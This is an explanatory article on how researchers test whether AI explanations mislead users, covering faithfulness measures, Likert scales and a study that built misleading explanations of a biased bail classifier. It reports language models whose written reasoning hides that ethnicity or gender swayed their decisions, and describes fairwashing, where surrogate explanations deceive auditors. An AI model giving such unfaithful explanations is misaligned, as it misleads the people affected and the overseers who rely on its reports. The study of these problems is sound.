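# Asking Users Whether AI Explanations Mislead Them: Likert Scales, Interviews and Direct Accuracy Questions

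## What it means for an explanation to mislead, and what users can be asked about it

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), an explanation is anything shown to a user as the reason for a system's output, such as a few sentences of text, a rule, a similar past case or a picture with some regions highlighted. The field of explainable AI (XAI) designs these explanations and often tests them by asking the people who read them. Researchers collect agreement ratings on questionnaires called Likert scales, hold interviews, or ask directly whether the system's answer or its explanation is correct. These methods all record what users think. An explanation misleads when it leaves a user believing something false about the answer, the world or the system, and users who have been misled rarely know it. How much researchers can learn about an explanation's accuracy from users' opinions therefore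 depends on what "accurate" means and how much of that accuracy users could have checked.

Suppose a lender's AI system refuses a woman a loan because of her postcode. It would have approved the same application from an address across the river. But the refusal letter gives the reason as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", followed by her income, $31,000. That wording is among the reasons a lender can tick on the sample refusal form in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the United States. The woman believes the letter and takes on extra work. When she applies again a year later, from the same address but with an income of $45,000, the system refuses her again.

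### Three meanings of "accurate"

Someone who calls the refusal letter accurate might mean that the system's answer was right, which for a loan could mean that the applicant would have failed to repay. They might mean that what the letter states is true, so the applicant does earn $31,000. Or they might mean that the letter describes what produced the answer, so income was the reason for the refusal. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. In the table below, the letter stays the same and only the facts behind it change.

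| Facts behind the letter | Was the refusal right? | Is the income figure true? | Did income produce the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She earns $31,000 and would have repaid. The system refused because of her postcode. | No | Yes | No |
| She earns $58,000, which a clerk mistyped as $31,000, and would have defaulted. The system refused because of her postcode. | Yes | No | No |
| She earns $58,000, which a clerk mistyped as $31,000, and would have repaid. The system refused because of the mistyped income. | No | No | Yes |
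| She earns $31,000 and would have defaulted. The system refused because of her income. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The applicant can check the income figure against a payslip, but she cannot see what the system did with her postcode. If she is refused the loan, nobody, including the lender, finds out whether she would have repaid it. This makes lending much harder to study in an experiment than exam questions with an answer key.

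*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, makes part of the same distinction. It uses "decision accuracy" for whether the system's judgement is correct and "explanation accuracy" for whether the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached that judgement, and it treats the two as independent. It also allows explanations to vary in detail, so a short one for a layperson can leave out a great deal and still be accurate about the main cause. In US lending, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons given for a refusal to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The postcode letter fails that requirement even though every figure in it is true.

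### Faithful and plausible explanations

XAI researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what made the system produce its output, and plausible if readers find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized other researchers for conflating the two, and pointed out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. The income letter is plausible, because people know that lenders care about income, but it is unfaithful. The CFPB's comment covers the opposite case by requiring a lender to disclose the real reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit. Its example is "age of automobile", which could be the true reason even though many applicants would find it baffling.

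Jacovi and Goldberg thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst kind. They imagined a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation for it. The judge takes the explanation for the system's actual reasoning, but would have hesitated if it had been baffling.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are unusually good at producing explanations of this kind. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *From Plausible to Actionable*. Developers tune the models to write coherent, helpful answers, and the models also tend to agree with the user, so the text fits what readers already expect. A model also has no access to the internal processes that generated its answer. When a user asks why it gave that answer, it generates the explanation by the same process as any other text. It may cite income only because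 people often mention income in refusal letters. People are not much better at explaining their own choices. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides a real counterpart of the loan example. It tests language models on pairs of loan applications that differ in a single detail. In one pair, a 55-year-old janitor reports an income of $156,564 and a credit score of 567. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, and in its written reasoning it treated the income as implausible for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud. It approved the application that described him as African American, and treated the same income as a strength. Neither explanation mentions ethnicity as a reason, and each reads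 well alone, so the effect of ethnicity is visible only when the two are compared.

One such pair proves little, because the researchers sampled only one response to each version, with some randomness, and a second run might have gone differently. Across 1,490 pairs, however, the model approved the minority version 6.0 percentage points more often, and where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited ethnicity only 1.7% of the time. A gap of that size also means that ethnicity changed the outcome in a minority of cases, so for most applicants the financial reasons in the text may have been a fair account.

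Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned the same idea into a measure. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. They then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else alone, and it chose the woman, now the other candidate, in 70%. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, and never gender. To score faithfulness, Matton and colleagues take each concept *C* in a question (gender, age, skills) and estimate two quantities:

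- the causal effect of *C*: how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when only *C* changes, averaged over the alternative values of *C*;
- the explanation-implied effect of *C*: how often the model's explanations present *C* as an influence.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across all its concepts, between how much a concept affected the answer and how often the explanations mention it. The score is close to 1 when the explanations mostly mention the concepts that mattered and mostly leave out the rest. In the loan system, the postcode would have a large effect but no mentions, while income would have little effect but many mentions, so those two concepts would pull the score below zero.

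Language models' explanations can still carry real information about their behaviour. In the experiments of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict what a given model would do, with and without seeing its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong guesses. But nothing in the way a model writes an explanation guarantees that it is informative, and fluency is a poor guide to which explanations are.

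### Three ways of asking

A Likert item is a single statement that people respond to by marking a number. A loan applicant, for example, might rate "The letter helped me understand why the lender refused my application" from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Researchers usually write several items on one theme, which together form a Likert scale, and add up or average each person's ratings. The resulting scores make it easy to compare groups, such as the readers of two different styles of letter.

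An interview starts with an open question, such as "Why do you think the lender turned you down?", and the researcher can follow up on the reply. Researchers then read the transcript and sort it into themes. The applicant might reply that she needs a better-paid job before she tries again. She has not assessed the letter, but anyone who knows about the postcode can tell from her reply that she holds a false belief.

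A direct accuracy question asks users for a judgement, which the researcher scores as right or wrong against a known truth. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI system's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and asked, "Do you think the AI's answer is correct?" Participants chose yes or no and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The wording matters because each meaning of accuracy needs its own answer key. For the original postcode letter, the correct answer is no to "Was the refusal right?", yes to "Is the income figure true?" and no to "Did the system refuse you because of your income?"

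A good score on one of these questions does not imply a good score on another. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and tell right answers from wrong ones well, but they would have learned nothing true about how the system works.

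### Properties and opinions

Whether the postcode produced the refusal is a fact about the system and the letter, and it stays the same whoever reads the letter. The applicant's rating depends on what she knows and what she expected to hear, so another reader may well give a different one. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms. A layperson finds it convincing, while a doctor reading the same text spots the flawed reasoning.

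In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues list users' ratings among the ways to measure whether an explanation is "meaningful", that is, understandable to its intended readers. Most of their methods for measuring an explanation's accuracy don't rely on people's judgement. For instance, researchers delete the parts of an input that the explanation marks as important and see whether the output changes. One accuracy method, however, does have people evaluate the explanations, combined with "sanity checks". Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from measures of accuracy altogether, since they hold that it measures only plausibility.

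Palod and colleagues incidentally showed that how well an explanation reveals an AI's reasoning can differ from how well users think it does. After each problem, they asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One group read the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model DeepSeek R1 wrote before it answered, and said yes 56.5% of the time. Another group read a post-hoc explanation, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote afterwards to defend R1's answer, and said yes 83.0% of the time. Reasoning traces may be unfaithful too, so the comparison is not between a true account and a false one. But V3 played no part in producing the answers and could only guess how R1 reached them, yet participants more often said its explanations helped them understand this.

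Noticing this required knowledge from outside the ratings. If a thousand applicants received the income letter and all marked "strongly agree", the average would be as high as possible and still compatible with every row of the table above. Neither more applicants nor closer agreement among them would help. To find out whether ratings vary with faithfulness, a researcher needs to compare ratings of letters known to give the real reason with ratings of letters known not to. The same applies to interview transcripts and yes-or-no verdicts.

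That independent knowledge is easier to get for some kinds of accuracy than for others. Researchers can check an exam answer against the answer key and an income against a payslip. To check what caused an output, they can change one input and see whether the output changes, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but with language models the result is an estimate. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that deleting a comma can change an answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that existing tests of faithfulness are proxies that rest on different assumptions, so their results vary with the task and the model. Experimenters can avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the false explanation themselves or by building a loan system around a rule they chose, but their participants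 then judge explanations that no working system produced.

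## A study that built misleading explanations and asked law students about them

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built both a classifier and the explanations of it, so they knew exactly where the two differed. The classifier used race and gender to label criminal defendants as risky or not risky to release on bail, but some of the explanations left race and gender out. The researchers then asked law students whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. The paper also defined "misleading" in a way that a survey could test.

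### Defining "misleading" by trust

A black box is a system whose inner workings its users cannot see. Lakkaraju and Bastani imagine a user who reads an explanation *E* of a black box *B* and then decides whether to trust *B*. They write O(*E*) = 1 if the user trusts *B*, and 0 if not. They assume there is a correct decision, O\*(*B*), which is 1 if *B* deserves trust and 0 if it doesn't. The explanation is misleading when O(*E*) ≠ O\*(*B*).

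The researchers find the correct decision by showing people *B* itself, with all its rules visible, and asking them whether they trust it. In practice, an explanation misleads if people who see only the explanation decide differently about whether to trust *B* than people who see *B* itself. An explanation could mislead by making a good system look bad, but the study tested only explanations that made a bad system look good.

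This is narrower than leaving someone with a false belief, because a reader can believe something untrue about a system and still make the same decision they would have made knowing the truth. An explanation can also do harm without changing people's trust. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, altered explanations to push people towards decisions that disadvantaged particular groups. In several tasks the decisions became less fair, but people's trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who saw ordinary explanations.

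Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanations are short lists of if-then rules that imitate the black box. To measure how good the imitation is, they use fidelity. They start from the relative error:

L(*E*, *B*) = the average, over all cases *x*, of ℓ(*E*(*x*), *B*(*x*))

Here ℓ is 0 when the explanation's rules and the black box give the same output for a case, and 1 when they differ. Fidelity is 1 − L(*E*, *B*), the share of cases on which the two agree.

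An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful, because fidelity compares only outputs. Suppose the lender that refuses people because of their postcode has records in which everyone on the refused side of the river earns less than $40,000 and everyone on the other side earns more. The rule "refuse anyone who earns less than $40,000" then matches the system on every record, so its fidelity is 100%, even though it gives the wrong reason every time. The error shows only when somebody breaks the pattern, like the applicant who raised her income to $45,000 without moving house. The rule predicts that the lender will approve her, but the lender refuses her again.

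### Why perfect fidelity is not enough

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the same point formally. They assume that users judge a system mainly by the features it uses, a feature being one item of information about each case. Users want to see some features (desired), object to others (prohibited) and don't mind about the rest. They accept an explanation if it includes the desired features, leaves out the prohibited ones and has high enough fidelity. The proof needs only two features:

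1. Each case has a desired feature *x*₁ and a prohibited feature *x*₂. The values of *x*₁ follow a bell curve centred on zero, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁.
2. The black box outputs 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise. It uses the prohibited feature, so users who saw its rule would reject it.
3. The explanation is the rule "output 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise". It uses only the desired feature, so users accept it.
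4. Because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal in every case, one is at least zero exactly when the other is. The two rules never disagree, so L(*E*, *B*) = 0 and fidelity is perfect.

The rules would disagree about a case with *x*₁ = 0.7 and *x*₂ = −0.7, but no such case ever occurs, so collecting more data would not reveal the difference. Someone who could test the black box on an invented case like this would find it at once.

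Real features are rarely perfect copies of each other, and a second theorem covers looser correlations. Let ε_R be the share of cases on which the best classifier without prohibited features disagrees with *B*. Let ε_A be the extra error that comes from explaining that permitted classifier with an acceptable explanation instead of the best possible one. Let ε₊ be the largest error that users will put up with. If *B* is untrustworthy and *E* is its best explanation of any kind, an acceptable but misleading explanation exists whenever

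L(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

The proof uses the fact that if two classifiers differ on a case, a third must differ from at least one of them. The error between two classifiers is therefore never more than the sum of their errors against the third. With invented numbers, if L(*E*, *B*) is 1%, ε_R is 2% and ε_A is 1%, the left side is 6%. Users content with 94% fidelity could then accept an explanation that hides the prohibited feature.

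Both theorems rest on an assumption about how users will react, so Lakkaraju and Bastani call the explanations "potentially" misleading. Only a survey could show whether people judge a system by the features shown in the explanation.

Other researchers studied the same possibility as a way to deceive auditors. *Fairwashing* (2019) describes a company that shows an auditor a simple model that imitates its real one but scores better on a measure of fairness. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such explanations can carry over to cases beyond the ones they were made to explain, so checking the simple model against fresh cases may not expose the deception. They concluded that detection would be difficult in practice.

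### Building the classifier and its explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. Each record has 37 features, including age, race, housing and criminal history, and a label, which is "risky" if the defendant fled or committed a new crime after release.

The researchers recruited 47 law students. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of how bail decisions work, and the other 31 reported at least some familiarity. Each student marked which of the 37 features were relevant to a defendant's risk and which a prediction should leave out. Students most often wanted to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

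The researchers then built a classifier that went against these preferences. It used race and gender, ignored jail time and failures to appear, and correctly classified 83.28% of the defendants in a test set. Its rules for Black defendants did not include criminal history, while its rules for everybody else used prior felonies, prior convictions and whether a case was active. One rule marked a Black man as risky if he paid no rent. Another marked Black defendants as risky if they had neither a live-in partner nor a college education.

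To produce the explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted MUSE, an existing method for finding short lists of rules that imitate a black box. MUSE scores each candidate list on its fidelity and on how easy it is to read, for example by how few conditions it has. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a prohibited feature and added a bonus to the score for each desired feature that appeared in the list. They used different settings of this method to produce three explanations of the same classifier.

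The most flattering explanation first sorts defendants by whether the current offence is a felony or a misdemeanour. It then marks a felony defendant as risky if he has an earlier arrest and has failed to appear in court before. A judge might use a similar checklist. The explanation agreed with the classifier on 98.2% of the test set, which held a quarter of the records, or about 8,000 people, so the two disagreed about roughly 140. Fidelity, the rate of agreement, is an average, so it doesn't show whether those 140 were a cross-section of defendants or mostly Black.

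### What the students answered

Forty-one of the students took part in the main survey. Each was randomly assigned to see either the classifier's own rules or one of the three explanations. The instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students had no time limit, and they then answered yes or no to the question "would you trust the underlying model enough to deploy it?" and wrote down their reasons.

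| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail time and failures to appear | Fidelity | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation that reveals race and gender | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with all four features left out | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the desired features | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

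Differences in fidelity are unlikely to explain these answers, since the explanation with the highest fidelity got only 10%. The two explanations without race and gender were misleading by Lakkaraju and Bastani's definition.

The explanation that revealed race and gender was not misleading by that definition, even though it was also partly false. It listed jail time and failures to appear, which the classifier never used. Students who believed the explanation would have misunderstood how the classifier worked, but a definition based on trust does not cover this error because the students distrusted the classifier anyway.

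### How much about ten people per group can show

Lakkaraju and Bastani give percentages without group sizes. The percentages are consistent with 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. These inferred counts add up to 40 students, one fewer than the 41 who took part.

With groups this small, a confidence interval shows how far the true rate might lie from the observed one. NIST's *Confidence intervals* gives a formula, the Wilson method, that suits almost any sample size:

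(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 8 out of 9, the formula gives (0.889 + 0.213 ± 0.296) / 1.427, or an interval from 57% to 98%. For the 1 student out of 11 who trusted the classifier itself, the interval is 2% to 38%.

These ranges are wide but do not overlap, so the main result holds up. It looks even firmer if the groups are combined by whether students saw race and gender. Only 2 of the 21 students who saw them said yes (3% to 29%), compared with 15 of the 19 who did not see them (57% to 91%).

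Some of the more specific claims are weaker. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most flattering explanation made students 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier. If one more of the 11 students had said yes, that ratio would have been 4.9. They also suggest that adding the desired features raised trust from 70% to 88%. But the confidence interval for the 70% figure (7 of 10 students) runs from 40% to 89% and covers most of the other group's interval, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

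The same caution applies to the researchers' proposed remedy, which was to let users explore the classifier by querying MUSE. A user could ask, for instance, how the classifier treats defendants of different races, and MUSE would return rules sorted by race. The six remaining students tried this, and one of them (16.7%) trusted the classifier afterwards. The researchers describe this as much closer to the 9.1% baseline, but the confidence interval for one in six runs from 3% to 56%. Even if the effect is real, querying may not have caused it, because the fixed explanation that mentioned race and gender produced about as much distrust without any.

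Before the main survey, the students had also told the researchers which features they objected to, and race and gender ranked highest. Answering that question may have made them look for those two features in the survey more carefully than other readers would, which could have widened the gap between the groups.

### What the yes-or-no answers leave open

A student's yes-or-no answer about deploying the classifier doesn't show whether they believed its explanation. One student might accept every rule in the explanation and still say no because they oppose any use of algorithms in bail decisions. Another might take the warning about correlations seriously, conclude that the classifier could be using race, and say yes because its predictions seemed sensible.

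According to Lakkaraju and Bastani, the students' written reasons showed that trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. So many of the students who said yes probably took the absence of race from the explanation to mean that the classifier did not use it, despite the warning. But the paper sums up the reasons in one sentence, without counts or quotations, so it is unclear how many students held that false belief and how many merely saw nothing to object to.

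Later researchers asked more specific questions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested the role of correlated features with 350 participants, who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. They trained one model to use the applicant's gender and another to use the applicant's university, which was sometimes a women's college. Both models favoured men. Participants rated how much they agreed that the system was fair across genders. Those who saw explanations recognized the unfairness more often than those who did not when the model used gender, but explanations made no significant difference when it used university.

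The explanations in that experiment came from the models' weights. The second model used university as a feature, and its explanation showed this. Participants still missed the bias because they did not connect the universities with gender. They rated the model less fair once Goyal and colleagues told them that it was biased and which universities were associated with women. A correlated feature can therefore hide discrimination even when nobody has tampered with the explanation.

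An explanation can also mislead people without leaving race out. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. They gave 83 participants profiles of candidates with varying amounts of accurate but irrelevant detail. Participants who saw the most detail gave the model an average trust score of 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. No participant fully identified what determined the predictions in their written answers.

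### A standard of truth that is itself an opinion

In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, the classifier counts as untrustworthy because 10 of about 11 law students said they would not deploy it. The researchers therefore don't have to impose their own view of what a good bail system looks like, but whether an explanation is misleading then depends on the opinions of a particular group of people.

Those opinions can change quickly. Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, asked members of the US public, computer scientists and lawyers whether tools that assess defendants before trial should take race or gender into account. Among members of the public given no further information, 90% preferred a tool that ignored race and 65% preferred one that ignored gender. Others first read a short argument that ignoring race could lead a tool to overestimate the risk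 that Black defendants pose, because police arrest Black men for minor offences more readily than white men. Support for using race then rose so much that the researchers could no longer detect an average preference for the tool that ignored it. The passage about gender also shifted opinion, and the effects were similar among lawyers and computer scientists.

The participants in that experiment compared two hypothetical tools, and the passage described a use of race that would help Black defendants. Lakkaraju and Bastani's classifier penalized Black men for not paying rent, and a short passage might not have changed students' minds about it. Still, law students' objections to using gender, in particular, could change. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a sentencing tool could consider gender without violating due process, because doing so made its predictions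 more accurate. If enough students came to agree with the court, an untrustworthy classifier that used gender could become trustworthy, and an explanation that hid gender could stop being misleading, even though neither had changed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani had also built the classifier themselves, so they knew that it used race and didn't have to rely on anyone's opinion. If they had asked the students "Does this classifier use the defendant's race?", the correct answer would have been yes in every group.

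## How Likert scales for explanations are built, scored and tested

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked each law student one yes-or-no question about trust. A Likert scale instead collects graded answers to several statements, and psychologists have standard methods for choosing the statements and testing whether they belong in the same scale. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, used those methods to build the Explanation Satisfaction Scale as part of a US defence research programme. Researchers still use it, and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints all eight of its items. Hoffman and colleagues designed their tests to show that the scale measures satisfaction. Whether a high score is also evidence that an explanation is true depends first on what the statements are about.

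### What the statements are about

Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. They listed qualities that earlier psychologists had linked to good explanations, such as completeness and usefulness, and turned them into statements. Users rate each one on a scale from 5 ("I agree strongly") to 1 ("I disagree strongly"). The table below paraphrases the eight statements and adds invented answers from the loan applicant whose letter gave her income as the reason when the real reason was her postcode.

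| Statement | Her rating | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
| I understand from the explanation how the system works | 5 | It refuses people who earn too little |
| The explanation is satisfying | 4 | The reason is clear and sounds fair |
| It has enough detail | 4 | It gives her income to the dollar |
| It seems complete | 5 | She has no cause to suspect another reason |
| It tells me how to use the system | 4 | She should apply again when she earns more |
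| It is useful to my goals | 5 | She knows what to change |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | 1 | The letter gives no error rate |
| It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | 2 | The letter hardly touches on this |

Her total is 30 out of 40, an average of 3.75 per item. A truthful letter that named her postcode might well have scored lower, because she would find that reason unsatisfying and could do little about it.

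None of the eight statements is about whether the explanation is true. The seventh mentions accuracy, but it refers to the system's accuracy. If the letter had falsely claimed that 99% of the lender's decisions were correct, a trusting reader would have had good reason to mark 5.

Hoffman and colleagues also wrote a companion list, the Explanation Goodness Checklist, for researchers who did not build the system. Its seven yes-or-no items cover nearly the same qualities as the scale. Independent experts might be able to compare an explanation with the system, but no item requires them to. This is surprising because slides by Hoffman (2019) put "Veridicality or Fidelity" at the top of a list of criteria for good explanations in the research literature.

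Hoffman and colleagues recommended measuring users' understanding separately from their satisfaction, and never offered the satisfaction scale as a test of truth. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the journal version of their paper, suggests asking users to predict what the system will do. It also warns that people may feel satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

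### How experts chose the items

The first draft of the scale had nine items. Hoffman and colleagues showed it to 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers, who marked each item as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Researchers usually summarize such votes with the content validity ratio (CVR), which Lawshe introduced in 1975. Genareo (2023), in *Calculating CVR*, explains that it depends only on how many raters call an item essential:

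CVR = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *n*ₑ is the number of raters who chose "essential" and *N* is the total number of raters. The ratio is +1 if everyone finds the item essential, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if nobody does.

Hoffman and colleagues also counted the "useful" votes. Suppose that 14 of the 35 raters call an item essential, 14 call it useful and 7 call it unnecessary. Lawshe's formula gives (14 − 17.5) / 17.5 = −0.20, a clear failure. Including the "useful" votes gives (28 − 17.5) / 17.5 = +0.60. With this method, items would score about +0.33 on average if raters ticked boxes at random, because two of the three boxes count in an item's favour.

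The reported averages ranged from 0.43 among raters with doctorates to 0.60 among computer scientists. Hoffman and colleagues compared them with a minimum of 0.50 from *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (Ayre and Scally, 2014). Two of the four groups of raters averaged below this minimum, and the comparison was already lenient because the minimum applies to Lawshe's stricter count. Hoffman and colleagues argued that with so many raters the results still showed reasonably high agreement.

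A perfect ratio would have shown only that XAI researchers considered the items suitable for measuring satisfaction. The raters did not judge whether satisfied users would have true beliefs, and nobody asked users which qualities mattered to them.

### Cronbach's alpha

Once people have filled in a scale, researchers check its internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items go together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

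α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here *k* is the number of items, and variance measures how widely people's answers spread. Suppose four applicants rate two items (5, 4), (4, 4), (2, 3) and (1, 1). The item variances are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to 4. The four totals are 9, 8, 5 and 2, with a variance of 7.5. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 4/7.5), or 0.93. The totals vary so much because people who rate one item highly also tend to rate the other highly. If the answers to the two items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would be 4 and alpha would be zero.

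Nothing in the formula depends on whether the letter they read was true.

Researchers generally treat an alpha of 0.7 or more as acceptable, and Hoffman and colleagues reported 0.86. They also reported an average correlation between items of 0.71. These two figures do not fit together. When all items have the same variance, alpha depends only on the number of items and their average correlation *r*:

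α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With eight items and an average correlation of 0.71, alpha would be 5.68/5.97, or 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation of about 0.43. Unequal variances can change alpha somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

The error is probably in the 0.71. Hoffman and colleagues report that single items correlated with the total score at between 0.41 and 0.76. If the items correlated with each other at 0.71, their correlations with the total would average about 0.86, above the highest one reported. If they correlated with each other at 0.43, that average would be 0.71. The researchers may therefore have printed the average correlation with the total under the wrong name. The journal version leaves out all these statistics. In the 2018 paper, the researchers also don't say whose ratings they used in the calculation.

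An alpha of 0.86 is respectable, but it was calculated from one set of answers and can change when other people use the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reports 0.746 for the same scale. Alpha also rises with the number of items. Doubling the scale from eight items to sixteen, with the average correlation between items still at 0.43, would raise alpha from 0.86 to 0.92 even though the new items were no better than the originals.

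### The test with good and bad explanations

Hoffman and colleagues also tested whether good explanations score higher on the scale than bad ones. The explanations covered how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how mobile phones give directions. A small group of experts produced the good explanations, and the researchers wrote the bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at Hoffman's institute rated explanations with the scale. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00.

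This result doesn't show that the raters noticed false statements. The researchers describe the bad versions as sparse, with irrelevant details and some incorrect statements, and any of these faults could have lowered the scores. The faults also varied by topic. The bad explanation of cruise control is full of technical terms such as "bidirectional screw-drive electric motor", and it wrongly states that the device keeps the engine's speed constant instead of the car's. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasting is easy to read. It describes a computer that looks up past hurricanes and picks the path they most often took, whereas the good version describes a mathematical model of the atmosphere. A rater who knew nothing about forecasting could have found the false version satisfying. Hoffman and colleagues don't report scores by topic, so readers can't tell whether any rater did.

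The printed statistics contain what look like two slips, which the journal version again neither repeats nor corrects, because it omits the whole test. The paper gives the result as F(1,6) = .455 with *p* < .08. F compares the difference between groups with the variation inside them, and a value of .455 would mean a *p* of about .5, or no sign of a difference at all. The printed means and standard deviations (3.40 for the good explanations and 11.46 for the bad) point to a misplaced decimal. If four people rated good explanations and four rated bad ones, then

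F = (42.75 − 30.00)² / (3.40²/4 + 11.46²/4) = 4.55

This value does fit a *p* just under .08, which is above the usual threshold of .05. The test therefore did not show that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad, though with eight raters only a very large difference could have reached significance.

The average of 42.75 is also odd, because eight items scored up to 5 can total at most 40. The raters may have used the nine-item draft, which has a maximum of 45. On either version, 30 is above the neutral midpoint, so the raters were on average mildly satisfied with explanations that the researchers had written to be bad. The large standard deviation for those explanations shows that the four raters disagreed widely about them.

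### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it is about, which psychologists call acquiescence or agreement bias. This bias can inflate scores on all eight items of the satisfaction scale, because agreement always raises the score. Someone who marks "I agree somewhat" eight times without reading anything scores 32 out of 40.

Researchers can guard against this by reversing some statements, for example "The explanation leaves out things I need to know". They score a reversed item as 6 minus the rating, so agreeing with it lowers the total. If four of the eight items were reversed, the person who agreed with everything would score 4 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 24, which is neutral.

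The nine-item draft had one reversed item, which described the explanation as containing irrelevant details. Hoffman and colleagues dropped it because many of the 35 raters found it confusing. Keeping it would have given researchers at least one way to spot people who agree with everything, though it would have done little to correct their scores, since a person who agreed with every item would still have scored 34 out of 45. However, hurried readers misread reversed items, and the raters' confusion suggests this one might have caused errors too. Hoffman and colleagues did keep a reversed item, "I am wary of the [tool]", in a separate scale they recommended for measuring trust.

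Agreement bias can also make a scale look more reliable than it is. For example, three people might ignore the content of the items and give every item the same score, one choosing 2, another 3 and another 4. Their answers to any two items would match perfectly, so alpha would be 1, the highest possible value.

People differ in how generously they rate explanations. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of 30 explanations by 206 people and found groups of generally high and generally low raters. This doesn't prove agreement bias, because some people may be easier to satisfy. The groups also differed in medical background and experience with machine learning, so some low raters may have had good reasons for their ratings.

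The bias matters most when a researcher reports a single average, such as 4 out of 5, as evidence that an explanation is good. It matters less in an experiment that randomly assigns people to a true or a false explanation, because both groups should include about the same share of people who habitually agree.

### Averaging answers that only have an order

Ratings on a Likert item have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. Moving from "neutral" to "agree somewhat" may take a much smaller change in opinion than moving from "agree somewhat" to "agree strongly". Researchers who code the ratings as 1 to 5 and average them treat every step as equal, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether they should.

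The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. Suppose four people read letter A and all mark 3, while four others read letter B and mark 2, 2, 2 and 5. Letter A has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.75. Now suppose that strong agreement represents a bigger step and is scored as 7 instead of 5. The order of the answers is unchanged, but letter B now has the higher average, 3.25 against 3.0. The median (the middle rating) is higher for letter A, while the share of readers who agree is higher for letter B.

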